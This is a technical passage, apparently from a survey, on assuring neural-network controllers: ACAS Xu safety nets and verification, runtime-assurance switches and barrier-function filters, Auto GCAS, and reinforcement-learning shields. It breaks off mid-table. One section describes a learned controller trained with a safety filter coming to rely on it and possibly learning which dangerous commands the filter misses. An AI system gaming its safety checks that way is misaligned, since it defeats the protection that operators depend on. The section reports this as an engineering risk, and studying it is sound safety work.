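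where the left side is the set of all advisories that the network can produce anywhere in the box and the right side is the set of advisories that the lookup table (LUT) gives for it. If the table advises "strong left" at all eight corners, the network must output "strong left" at every point inside. If some corners have "clear of conflict" and others "weak left", the network may output either.

Testing sample points cannot settle this, because a wrong answer may lie between them. Damour and colleagues therefore use verification tools, starting with DeepPoly, a fast one that computes bounds on the network's outputs over the whole box. The network chooses the advisory with the lowest output, so if the output for "strong left" is at most 12, for example, and every other output is at least 15, it must choose "strong left" throughout. The bounds are wider than the true ranges, so they sometimes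 overlap even when the network behaves correctly, and DeepPoly then returns "unknown".

The unknown boxes go to two slower tools, Reluplex and Planet, which analyse the networks exactly. Each neuron in these networks outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. In either case its behaviour is linear and easy to handle, but 300 neurons with two cases each allow up to $2^{300}$ combinations. The tools have to exclude most of these combinations without examining each one.

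If the proof still fails, the box goes into the safety net together with its table entries. In flight, a check module determines every second which box the encounter is in. It uses the stored entries if the box is in the safety net and calls the network if it is not.

Damour and colleagues applied this procedure to the Stanford networks and to two designs of their own, one with 50 neurons in every hidden layer and one whose layers narrow from 128 neurons to 16.

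| Network design | DeepPoly | Reluplex and Planet | Storage for failed boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 14 minutes | 63 hours | 974 kB |
| 50 neurons per layer | 15 minutes | 48 hours | 4.1 kB |
| 128 narrowing to 16 | 16 minutes | 56 hours | 4.0 kB |

A failed box takes 24 bytes, enough for two opposite corners with three coordinates each. The storage figures therefore correspond to about 41,000 failed boxes for the Stanford design and about 170 for each of the others. The table entries would need additional space.

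Later accounts are less favourable to the new designs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which continues this work, gives them safety nets of 162 kB and 39 kB. Pagetti reports that verification succeeded in 84% of the boxes for the Stanford networks and in 90 to 94% for three other networks. Even at 84%, the failed boxes would take up only about 1.2 MB, so the safety net is small for this restricted problem whichever figures are right.

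### What agreement with the table guarantees

The two new designs agreed with the table on 95.4% and 95.8% of its entries, but these averages are a poor measure of safety. Beyond 10,000 feet the table advises "clear of conflict" 95% of the time, so a program that always gave this answer would also score 95% there. Below 5,000 feet only 15% of the advice is "clear of conflict", and most of the rest is a strong turn. The networks are less accurate at short range, where the costs of different advisories are often nearly equal. DeepPoly also fails more often there, and the slower tools have to do most of the checking where the system is steering one aircraft away from another.

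The safety net supports a claim about every state in the region it covers, rather than only about the average. In 87% of the boxes the table gives a single advisory, so a successful proof there means that the network and the table agree exactly. Damour and colleagues write that their system's output is guaranteed to be exactly the same as the table's, which seems too strong for the other 13%. If one corner of a box has "strong left" and another has "strong right", their property allows the network to give either advisory anywhere in the box.

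The guarantee also depends on the verification tools, some of which can give wrong results because computers round decimal numbers. If the tools' results are correct, the guarantee is much stronger than a test result. The only part that has to work in flight is a list of boxes and some table entries. Damour and colleagues included the guarantee in an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence to a safety claim. The case has about 120 elements and was written with aviation certification rules in mind.

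### Fixed speeds and a single altitude

The 304,000 boxes cover an ownship flying at 438 feet per second (about 480 km/h) and an intruder at 414 (about 450 km/h). Damour and colleagues justify using only these speeds by saying they are usually the worst case and that the table's decisions are similar for slower aircraft.

Letting both speeds vary increases the number of boxes to 36.8 million. The paper prints this as "36,784.10^6", where the comma is a decimal comma, since 36.784 million is exactly 304,000 × 121, the number that eleven intervals for each speed would give. These boxes still cover only $\tau = 0$, one of the nine values for which there are networks.

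Pagetti reports that, for this larger problem, verifying the Stanford networks would have taken more than a year. Verifying a network trained with adversarial examples (inputs chosen to provoke errors) took 29 days, and the proof succeeded in 93.4% of the boxes. For another network, verification took three days and the proof succeeded in 92.9%.

A failure rate of 6.6% leaves about 2.4 million failed boxes. Each now needs 40 bytes for its corners, so the list would take about 97 MB in Damour and colleagues' format, about 40 times the size of the Stanford networks. Marking every box with a single bit instead would take less than 5 MB, though the table entries for the failed boxes would still have to be stored. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* addresses the storage problem by studying how a network's depth, width, activation function and output format affect the combined size. It also provides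 public implementations for two collision-avoidance systems, HCAS for horizontal and VCAS for vertical manoeuvres.

### Correct advisories that still end in a collision

Damour and colleagues check one decision at a time, as does most research on these networks. A typical property is that the system commands a turn whenever the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Engineers call such checks open-loop because they ignore how the aircraft moves in response. A system that commands a left turn for ten seconds and then a right turn for ten seconds satisfies this property throughout, but the aircraft may end up pointing at the intruder again. A closed-loop check follows the whole sequence of advisory, movement, new position and next advisory.

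Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the 45 Stanford networks in closed loop. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, an ownship that follows each advisory immediately and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. If a system is unsafe even under these conditions, better sensors or pilots can't be expected to fix the problem.

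The method starts from the collision and works backwards. It divides all states in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart into about 1.27 million sets. For each set, it calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and discards every position from which the networks would have issued a different advisory. It then repeats this step, going back one second at a time. If no earlier positions remain, no encounter can end in that set. If the remaining positions include one where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, there is a normal starting position from which the advisories lead to a collision.

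Bak and Tran rounded the state to a grid before passing it to a network, so they only had to run the network on a finite number of inputs. Whenever they found a collision in this rounded system, they replayed it with the original networks and no rounding.

They usually found a collision within a minute, and the replays confirmed that the original networks were unsafe. In one case, the ownship was slow and collided with the intruder even though the system commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range. In another, an intruder was approaching from behind, and the ownship was already moving out of its path when the system turned the ownship back into it. A third collision followed a sudden change in command from "weak left" to "strong right". The command changed just as the angle $\theta$ jumped from $-180$ to $+180$ degrees, which are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's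 input range.

Random simulation would easily have missed some of these. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained about 17 collisions on average. With the altitude difference shrinking during the encounter, the average was 0.07, so most batches of 1.5 million contained none. By the rule of three, a batch with no collisions would support a collision rate of at most 2 per million, even though a directed search finds a collision in under a minute.

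The collisions are also a reason to doubt analyses that fix the speeds. In the simulated collisions at equal altitude, the ownship averaged 133 feet per second and the intruder 998, far from the nearly equal speeds that Damour and colleagues treated as the worst case. Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe in about a minute when they fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second, but the same networks were unsafe over the full range of speeds.

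Restricting the ownship to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second also produced a proof, but those speeds, about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h, are of little use to a drone. This result also needs more work, because the calculation checks separation only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 2,000 feet per second could pass through the whole 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. The collisions that Bak and Tran found don't depend on this simplification.

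Bak and Tran analyzed the networks but not the table, so their analysis doesn't establish whether the compression caused these collisions. A perfect copy of the table might avoid the second collision if the table gives different advice there. For the slow ownship, they suggest activating the system at a greater distance or adding a "do not turn" advisory. The table has no such advisory either, so copying it more accurately would not provide one.

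### Errors in the reference tables

Nobody can prove that a collision-avoidance table prevents every collision, because some encounters begin too late for any manoeuvre to help. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) instead asked how often the table gives advice that isn't provably safe when safe advice is available. They worked with the ACAS X development team under US Federal Aviation Administration sponsorship. They studied ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, which advises pilots to climb or descend but not to turn.

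For each advisory, Jeannin and colleagues derived a safe region, the set of intruder positions from which a pilot who follows the advisory will avoid a near collision. A near collision means less than 500 feet of horizontal and 100 feet of vertical separation. For "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", they assumed the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity until reaching that rate and then holds it. The ownship's path is then a parabola followed by a straight line, and an intruder position is in the safe region if the intruder stays clear of that path by the required distances. They proved the regions safe with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. They then compared the regions with the table's advice at all 648.6 billion combinations of grid values.

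About 15 billion points, or 2.3%, were counterexamples if the pilot reacted after three seconds, and 2.4% were if the pilot reacted at once. In one of them, the ownship is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The intruder is 1,200 feet above it and 4,000 feet away, descending at the same rate. The horizontal gap closes at 180 feet per second, so the aircraft meet horizontally in about 22 seconds. If the ownship keeps climbing, it gains about 1,110 feet while the intruder loses as much, and they pass with more than 1,000 feet between them. But the table advises "do not climb". The ownship levels off after gaining about 155 feet, the intruder descends to about 90 feet above the ownship's original altitude, and they pass less than 70 feet apart vertically.

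The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, and the developers began to improve it. Other counterexamples led to design changes.

The 2.3% is not a collision rate, because Jeannin and colleagues assumed that the pilot follows an advisory indefinitely, whereas the real system would often correct it a few seconds later. They also left out turns, intruders with their own avoidance system, and the adjustments that ACAS X makes to the table's scores in flight. They examined the airliner version, so their numbers don't apply to the ACAS Xu tables. But their results do show that a table produced by careful optimisation can contain advice that makes an encounter worse.

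Damour and colleagues' design would not detect such an error. The network is trained to match the table, the proof uses the table as its standard, and the safety net consists of the table, so all three would contain the same mistake. In Littlewood and Rushby's terms it would be a common fault, and agreement between the network and the table would not reduce its probability.

Jeannin and colleagues also found that, because ACAS X interpolates scores between grid points, an advisory that is not the best at any corner of a grid cell can be the best inside it. If the ACAS Xu table is interpolated in the same way, comparing a network only with the advisories at the corners could count the correct answer as an error.

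### Using a proven envelope as the specification

If a table can be wrong, a set of actions proven safe may be a better standard for a network. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses a control envelope, which lists every action that is safe in a given state. The network can choose any of these actions, for example to save energy or avoid unnecessary alarms.

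They explain the method with the example of a car following another that drives at constant speed. Suppose the follower is closing at 10 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s² and makes one decision per second. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² for the next second, it uses up 11 metres of the gap. It is then closing at 12 m/s and needs another 14.4 metres to slow to the lead car's speed. An envelope can therefore allow this acceleration if the gap is more than 25.4 metres and forbid it otherwise. Full braking is always allowed.

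The envelope comes with an invariant, a set of states that the car never leaves if it starts inside and takes only allowed actions. In the example, these are the states in which the gap is still large enough to brake. Engineers prove this once, without reference to any network. What remains is to prove about the network that

$$\text{state in the invariant} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{network's action in the envelope}.$$

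This is an open-loop property, so a verification tool can check it without simulating the car. The result also applies to the closed loop, because each allowed action leads to another state in the invariant, where the network again chooses an allowed action, for as long as the car drives. Closed-loop tools typically cover only a limited number of seconds.

Physical envelopes contain squares and products, as in the braking distance $v^2/2a$, but standard network verification tools accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a procedure that divides a nonlinear question into linear ones and examines exactly any regions still in doubt. They applied it to networks for vertical collision avoidance. They proved safety for an unlimited time in some scenarios, and in others they listed every region where the network leaves the envelope. Engineers could use the list to retrain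 the network or to decide where a fallback must take over, much as Damour and colleagues use their failed boxes.

The method suits aircraft well because proven envelopes, such as those of Jeannin and colleagues, already exist. Its guarantee still depends on the model on which the envelope is based. If that model covers only intruders that fly straight, an aircraft whose network never leaves the envelope may still collide with an intruder that turns.

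### Compressing the table without learning

Engineers used neural networks here only because the lookup table was too big. In *Verification of Neural Network mechanisms of ACAS-Xu*, Boniol points out that the networks approximate the table and so introduce safety and verification problems. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol et al., 2026) examines a method that requires no training.

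A binary decision diagram represents a yes-or-no function, such as whether the table advises a strong left turn at a given position. Engineers write the position of each table entry as a string of bits, and the diagram tests one bit after another until it reaches an answer. It saves space by leaving out tests that don't affect the answer and by storing identical parts only once. For example, a table with 64 distances and 64 angles has 4,096 entries. If every entry in the farther half is "clear of conflict", a single test of the first distance bit is enough for all 2,048 of them. Three diagrams, each giving one bit of the answer, can encode which of the five advisories applies.

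The diagram returns exactly the advisory in the table, and engineers can confirm this by comparing every entry. This removes the learned component, so they no longer need to verify a network or provide a safety net. The amount of memory saved depends on how regular the table is and on the order in which the diagram tests the bits. ACAS Xu's long-range entries should compress well because nearly all of them are "clear of conflict", while close-range entries will need more space because the advice changes frequently. A diagram that stores only advisories cannot interpolate between scores.

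Engineers can get similar exactness while keeping the network. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* proposes rounding the network's inputs to a fixed grid that includes the table's grid points. The network can then receive only a finite number of inputs, so engineers can run it on all of them and find every disagreement with the table at those grid points without Reluplex or DeepPoly. Rounding loses some accuracy between grid points, though the paper reports that accuracy remains acceptable for ACAS Xu. Neither rounding nor a decision diagram corrects a wrong table entry, so engineers would still have to compare the advice with safe regions proved independently of the table.

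## Backup controllers and safety filters in flight

The ACAS Xu safety net only replaces one advisory with another. When a learned controller steers an aircraft directly, the fallback must take over while recovery is still possible. Aerospace engineers call this kind of protection runtime assurance. Its two main forms are a switch that hands control to a backup controller and a safety filter that changes a command only as far as safety requires.

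### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for the switch is the Simplex architecture, which Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues credit in *GURU* (2026) to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running. It has the same parts as Rueß and Burton's emergency braking example: an unverified high-performance controller, a simpler verified one, and a monitor that switches between them. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor can also return control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable again.

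The proof covers only the backup and the monitor. It holds whatever the main controller does, so engineers need not repeat it when they retrain or replace that controller (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). In the Neural Simplex Architecture, a version by Phan and colleagues, the main controller is a neural network (*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, 2026). *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such protection as a practical complement to testing and proof as long as nobody can completely verify a realistic learned system.

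### Why the edge of safety is too late

Suppose a drone is flying straight at a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². The safety requirement is that the gap to the wall stays above zero, and the drone meets it until the moment of impact. If the monitor triggers full braking only when the gap is 1 metre, the drone still hits the wall at 9.5 m/s.

Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set $C$ contains every state that meets the requirement now. The recoverable set $R$, which they call the safe set, contains only the states from which the backup can keep meeting it forever:

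$$R=\{x : \phi_b(t;x)\in C \ \text{ for all } t\ge 0\}.$$

Here $\phi_b(t;x)$ is the state the drone reaches after time $t$ if the backup takes over in state $x$. If the backup is full braking, $R$ contains the states in which the gap is at least $v^2/(2\times 5)$, or 10 metres at 10 m/s.

The monitor must act before the drone leaves $R$. In Hobbs and colleagues' algorithm, it therefore calculates where the learned command would put the drone by the next decision. If that state is in $R$, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise, the backup takes over. This makes $R$ an invariant, like the one behind Teuber and colleagues' control envelopes, except that the monitor checks each command in flight and nobody has to prove anything about the network.

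Suppose the monitor checks commands ten times a second and the learned controller keeps commanding the drone to coast. Starting from a gap of 15 metres, the drone covers 1 metre between checks, so the monitor accepts five commands and rejects the sixth. The backup then brakes fully from 10 metres, and the drone stops with no distance to spare, so engineers usually add a buffer.

### Correcting a command with a barrier function

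A safety filter starts from a function $h(x)$ that is zero or positive in the safe states and negative outside them. For the drone,

$$h = \text{gap} - \frac{v^2}{2\times 5},$$

which is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. The set $h \ge 0$ is the same recoverable set as before. The filter then limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h.$$

$h$ may fall quickly when it is large, but the permitted rate shrinks with $h$ and reaches zero at the boundary, so a drone that starts inside the safe set never leaves it. $h$ is called a control barrier function if every safe state has an available command that satisfies this condition.

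At a gap of 15 metres and a speed of 10 m/s, $h = 15 - 10 = 5$ metres. The gap shrinks at the drone's speed, and an acceleration $a$ changes the stopping distance, so

$$\dot h = -v - \frac{v\,a}{5} = -10 - 2a.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the condition is $-10 - 2a \ge -5$, which gives $a \le -2.5$ m/s². If the learned controller commands the drone to coast ($a = 0$), the filter changes the command to braking at 2.5 m/s², the nearest permitted value. A command to brake at 4 m/s² passes unchanged.

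In general, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each decision:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u}\ \lVert u - u_{\text{des}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x),$$

where $u_{\text{des}}$ is the command from the learned controller and $u_{\text{act}}$ is the one the vehicle carries out. For most vehicle models the condition is linear in $u$, so a standard solver can find the answer quickly. Engineers can also add further conditions, such as a speed limit or a no-fly zone, and the solver looks for the nearest command that meets them all.

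Engineers must choose $h$ carefully. If $h$ is just the gap, then $\dot h = -v$, which does not contain the acceleration, so the filter has nothing to adjust. If $h$ is based on stronger brakes than the drone has, the filter can require more braking than the drone can produce. With the correct $h$, the condition at the boundary is $a \le -5$, which requires exactly the braking available. Hobbs and colleagues still recommend a backup controller in case the solver finds no permitted command.

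### Switches and filters in simulation

With $\alpha = 1$, the filter starts to correct a coasting drone at a gap of 20 metres, and the switch intervenes only at 10. The filter also brakes more gently. If it takes over at 15 metres, its braking starts at 2.5 m/s² and peaks at about 3.9, whereas the switch immediately brakes at 5. With $\alpha = 2$, the filter would still only just allow coasting at 15 metres and would have to brake harder afterwards.

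Hobbs and colleagues simulated the same kind of problem with two switches and two filters. One switch and one filter used a safe set worked out in advance, while the other two methods simulated the backup's path during operation. The vehicle started at rest 1.75 units from an obstacle, the main controller constantly commanded full acceleration towards it, and each method made ten decisions a second. The two switches behaved almost identically, and so did the two filters. The filters were slightly more cautious because of the $\alpha$ term. Whether a method switched or filtered therefore affected the motion much more than how it found the safe set.

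A switch can also chatter, or alternate rapidly between the two controllers, which can wear out actuators and make a ride unpleasant. One remedy is to keep the backup in control until a separate release condition is met. A filter avoids most chatter because its corrections change smoothly, but it needs more computation.

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) applies these methods to one spacecraft approaching another, where recovery is much slower. In a related simulation by Hobbs and colleagues, a 50-kilogram spacecraft has thrusters that produce at most 0.5 newtons in each direction, which limits its acceleration to 0.01 m/s². Leaving orbital effects aside, it needs 100 seconds and 50 metres to cancel a speed of 1 m/s. Instead of stopping the spacecraft, the backup can steer it onto a path where it circles the target at a safe distance without thrust.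 The monitor checks that the spacecraft can still reach such a path.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best flight record for a Simplex design comes from the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It mostly protects human pilots, who take the place of the unverified controller. Auto GCAS continually predicts the path of one recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the F-16 to wings level and pulls up at 5g. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

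In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. Hobbs and colleagues report that his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

After a rescue in July 2020, the Air Force Research Laboratory credited the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. Its later page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives the highest figure, at least 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Attributing a save can be difficult. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* describes three incidents with F-22s, which use a different version of the system. The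 Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin accepts only one.

These counts show that the system works in real emergencies, but they don't give a failure rate because they leave out missed emergencies and unnecessary recoveries. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights, with no failures. By the rule of three, this supports a failure rate of at most about 1 in 560 for recoveries under similar conditions.

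Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The Air Force Research Laboratory claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these deaths. A protective system that fails on 2% of demands fails 20 times as often as the limit for Sizewell B's primary system allows, but it is still very valuable to a pilot who would otherwise have no protection.

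The record is harder to apply to learned controllers, because they may need the backup much more often. If a pilot needs rescuing once in 100,000 flight hours and the backup fails 2% of the time, there is one crash in 5 million hours. With the same backup, a learned controller that needed rescuing once an hour would crash about every 50 hours. The learned controller's own reliability therefore still matters, and Hobbs and colleagues say that some confidence in the main controller is still needed even with runtime assurance.

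### Learned controllers in aircraft and in orbit

Real vehicles have recently flown under learned controllers, but few published results cover their automatic protection. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*. They used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to choose where a small satellite should point, and tested it in orbit on a CubeSat made of six standard units. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun.

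Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests on the flight processor and eight with the satellite's control hardware. The processor tests exposed an error in the calculation of the pointing commands and showed that the network was issuing them too often for the satellite to settle. In orbit, the Sun moved towards the target direction, and the network turned the sensor away to keep it clear of the Sun. After about 1,250 seconds the sensor was no longer within 30 degrees of the target, but it never broke the 45-degree limit. Simulations that started from the satellite's actual initial state matched the flight closely.

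A separate statistical monitor, BetterNet, predicted the loss of pointing accuracy. It uses the network's internal activity to estimate how well the network will perform, and this estimate began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the network missed the requirement. This warning is useful, but BetterNet is itself fitted to simulation data and cannot provide a conditional guarantee.

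The team's framework also includes a safety filter, but they leave the analysis of its performance to future work. The flight is therefore evidence that a learned controller can respect a limit in orbit, but it does not show that a filter can enforce one. The team also notes that a filter on the network's output cannot directly limit torque or rotation speed, because the network outputs pointing directions rather than motor commands.

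Tests with fighter aircraft have given the controller a larger role. In July 2026 a modified F-16 began flight tests with an AI agent in control, according to Military Embedded Systems' *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA* (DARPA is the US military's research agency). Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, reports that the aircraft also make piloted flights. D'Urso (2026), in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, describes the tests as "human-on-the-loop", meaning that a person supervises the agent and can intervene. Human supervision is a different kind of protection from a verified backup controller, and these flights do not yet provide evidence about verified backups.

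In April 2026, AI agents used live infrared data to steer the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that the Air Force modified for research, towards an airborne target. In a parallel programme, engineers installed another company's autonomous agent and tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* announces these tests but does not report how often the rules intervened or whether they ever failed to.

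### Weak brakes and tailwinds

Every guarantee so far assumes that the model of the vehicle is correct. If the drone's brakes deliver only 4 m/s² instead of 5, the switch still triggers at 10 metres, and the drone hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. The filter with $\alpha = 1$, starting at 15 metres, would avoid the collision because, with these numbers, it happens to need no more than about 3.9 m/s² of braking. A larger $\alpha$ could remove that margin.

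Hobbs and colleagues suggest building the error into the model. Engineers state the largest disturbance they expect and require the condition on $h$ to hold for every disturbance up to that size. Suppose a gusting tailwind can push the drone towards the wall with up to 1 m/s². The drone can then count on only 4 m/s² of braking, so its stopping distance at 10 m/s is 12.5 metres and $h$ falls from 5 to 2.5. In the worst case the condition becomes

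$$-10 - \frac{10}{4}(a+1) \ge -2.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \le -4 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

The filter now brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 2.5, even when there is no wind. If several disturbances can occur together, checking the extreme combinations is often enough, which keeps the calculation manageable. The guarantee is still conditional, because a gust stronger than the engineers allowed for can push the drone out of the safe set. However, engineers can measure winds and brakes in advance, unlike a network's next mistake.

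A wrong measurement can be more dangerous than a wrong model. If an F-16's navigation unit reported the wrong attitude, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks its inputs and does not start a recovery if a component it depends on has failed.

### Finding the recoverable set of a complex vehicle

The drone's recoverable set can be written as one formula because the drone's state is only a position and a speed. A model of an aircraft may have twelve variables. A grid with ten values for each would contain a trillion points, and calculating which of them are recoverable would take a great deal of computation. Mathematical methods can find a smaller set without a grid, but that set may leave out many safe states, so the monitor would intervene too often.

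The usual alternative is to check only the current situation. The monitor simulates the backup controller from the state that the learned command would produce, and accepts the command if the simulated path breaks no constraint and ends in a state known to be safe. A drone could end in a hover, and an aeroplane, which cannot stop in the air, could end by circling at a safe altitude. Auto GCAS works similarly, using a single manoeuvre that pilots already know from training.

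This method allows even an unverified backup. Hobbs and colleagues describe a monitor that treats the backup's path as a proposal and stores it only if it passes a check. If the backup later fails to propose a safe path, the vehicle follows the last stored one. The safety argument then depends on the checking program, which can be fairly simple.

Small errors in simulation grow along the predicted path, so long recoveries are less certain than short ones. The monitor checks the path only at separate moments, so the vehicle could break a constraint between checks. Engineers can allow for this by using shorter time steps or tighter constraints.

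Handling several hazards at once is harder still. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and also leave its permitted area, separate backups may call for different manoeuvres. One approach is to deal with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, even if the aircraft briefly crosses the boundary. An integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both hazards, but it costs more to develop. When several vehicles have their own controllers, engineers must also consider how the backups affect one another. For example, if two drones swerve to avoid a collision, each may move into the other's new path. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* presents a Distributed Simplex Architecture for such groups, but describes the problem as substantially harder than protecting one vehicle.

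### False interventions

The developers of Auto GCAS required the system first to do no harm, second not to interfere, and third to prevent collisions. They ranked collision prevention below non-interference because the system can't protect pilots who switch it off. During development, one pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots do so.

To decide when a recovery was unnecessary, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers used the results to choose a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system starts a recovery less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late, an alert pilot would already have acted, so the recovery does not count as a nuisance. In a dive like the student's in 2016, at 900 feet per second or more, an aircraft loses at least 1,350 feet of altitude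 in 1.5 seconds. For low flying, pilots can choose a mode with smaller buffers, which gives less protection.

Every extra buffer for wind, weak brakes or sensor errors makes the recoverable set smaller and the backup controller's interventions more frequent. Operators annoyed by these interventions might switch the backup off or widen its limits until it hardly ever acts. With Auto GCAS, pilots could show the developers what margin was acceptable. A learned controller can't provide that feedback, so engineers have to count the interventions and judge how much each one disrupts the mission.

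### Training with the filter switched on

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trying out actions, some of them dangerous, so designers may want to run the filter during training as well. This lets a physical robot explore without breaking its limits. Designers could instead subtract reward for unsafe behaviour, but Hobbs and colleagues note that such penalties are difficult to weigh against the rest of the reward. The CubeSat team also expects filters to speed up learning, though its orbital test does not compare training with and without one.

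The controller can come to rely on the filter. Suppose designers reward the drone for getting close to the wall quickly. With the filter on, a network that always commands full acceleration can score very well because the filter does all the braking, so the network never has to learn to brake. In operation, it would spend much of its time at the edge of what the filter permits. If a gust exceeded the assumed limit or the filter failed, the network would keep commanding full acceleration.

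Designers can discourage this by penalising the network whenever the filter changes a command. The network should then learn to stay further from the limits. But it may also learn which dangerous commands the filter misses, as can happen when a checker's verdicts are used in training. In that case, Littlewood and Rushby's product bound no longer applies. The conditional guarantee still holds as long as the filter is correct and its assumptions are met.

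In 2021 Hobbs and colleagues wrote that researchers were still working out the right way to include a filter in training. Engineers can still measure how much a controller depends on its filter by running it in simulation with the filter off and counting how often it breaks a limit. This count indicates how much protection would remain if the filter failed. The same test works for controllers trained with shields, which use logical rules instead of a model of continuous motion.

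## Shields that block unsafe actions in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward. Over many episodes it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect as much reward as possible.

Trial and error can damage a real machine during training, and a fully trained policy can be dangerous too. Suppose a shortcut earns a delivery robot 10 extra points per trip, but 1% of shortcut trips end in a crash, with a penalty of 500 points. Crashes subtract an average of 5 points per trip, so the policy with the highest average score still takes the shortcut and crashes about once in a hundred trips.

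A shield blocks dangerous actions, whereas raising the penalty for a crash only adds a soft constraint. Shields are similar to the safety filters used in continuous control, but engineers build them from a finite list of states and from logical rules, which can also cover the order and timing of actions.

### From a specification to a game

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the construction with a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the inlet valve is open. The agent operates the valve and tries to save heating energy, without knowing in advance how energy use depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

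Engineers write these requirements in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events:

$$\mathbf{G}(0<\mathit{level}<100)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{G}\big((\mathit{open}\wedge\mathbf{X}\,\mathit{close})\rightarrow(\mathbf{XX}\,\mathit{close}\wedge\mathbf{XXX}\,\mathit{close})\big)$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "at all times" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "one second later". The second part requires a valve that is open now and closed in the next second to stay closed for the two seconds after that. A matching formula covers opening.

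The engineers also need an abstraction, a simplified model that lists everything that can follow each action. In one second, the tank's level can rise by 0 to 2 litres if the valve is open and fall by 0 to 1 litre if it is closed. The abstraction must include every outcome that can happen, but it may also include some that never do, and it doesn't need probabilities.

A program then combines the specification and the abstraction into a safety game. In each turn, the controller chooses an action and an opponent chooses any outcome that the abstraction permits. The controller loses if the game reaches a state that violates the specification. The winning region $W$ is the set of states from which the controller can avoid ever losing, whatever the opponent does. $W$ plays the same role as the recoverable set of a backup controller, but the controller in the game may use any sequence of actions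 to stay in it.

To find $W$, the program works backwards from the set $D_0$ of states that violate the specification:

$$D_{k+1}=D_k\cup\{s:\text{every action in } s \text{ has a possible outcome in } D_k\}.$$

When a round adds no new states, the calculation has reached a fixed point, and all the states left over belong to $W$. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in $W$:

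$$\mathit{allowed}(s)=\{a:\text{every possible outcome of } a \text{ in } s \text{ lies in } W\}.$$

### The water tank by hand

A state of the tank consists of the level, the valve's position and how many more seconds the valve must stay in that position. With the level measured in whole litres, the calculation takes only a few rounds.

| Round | Dangerous states added near the top | Dangerous states added near the bottom |
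|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 litres or more | 0 litres |
| 1 | 98 or 99 litres, valve must stay open for 1 or 2 more seconds | 1 litre, valve must stay closed for 1 or 2 more seconds |
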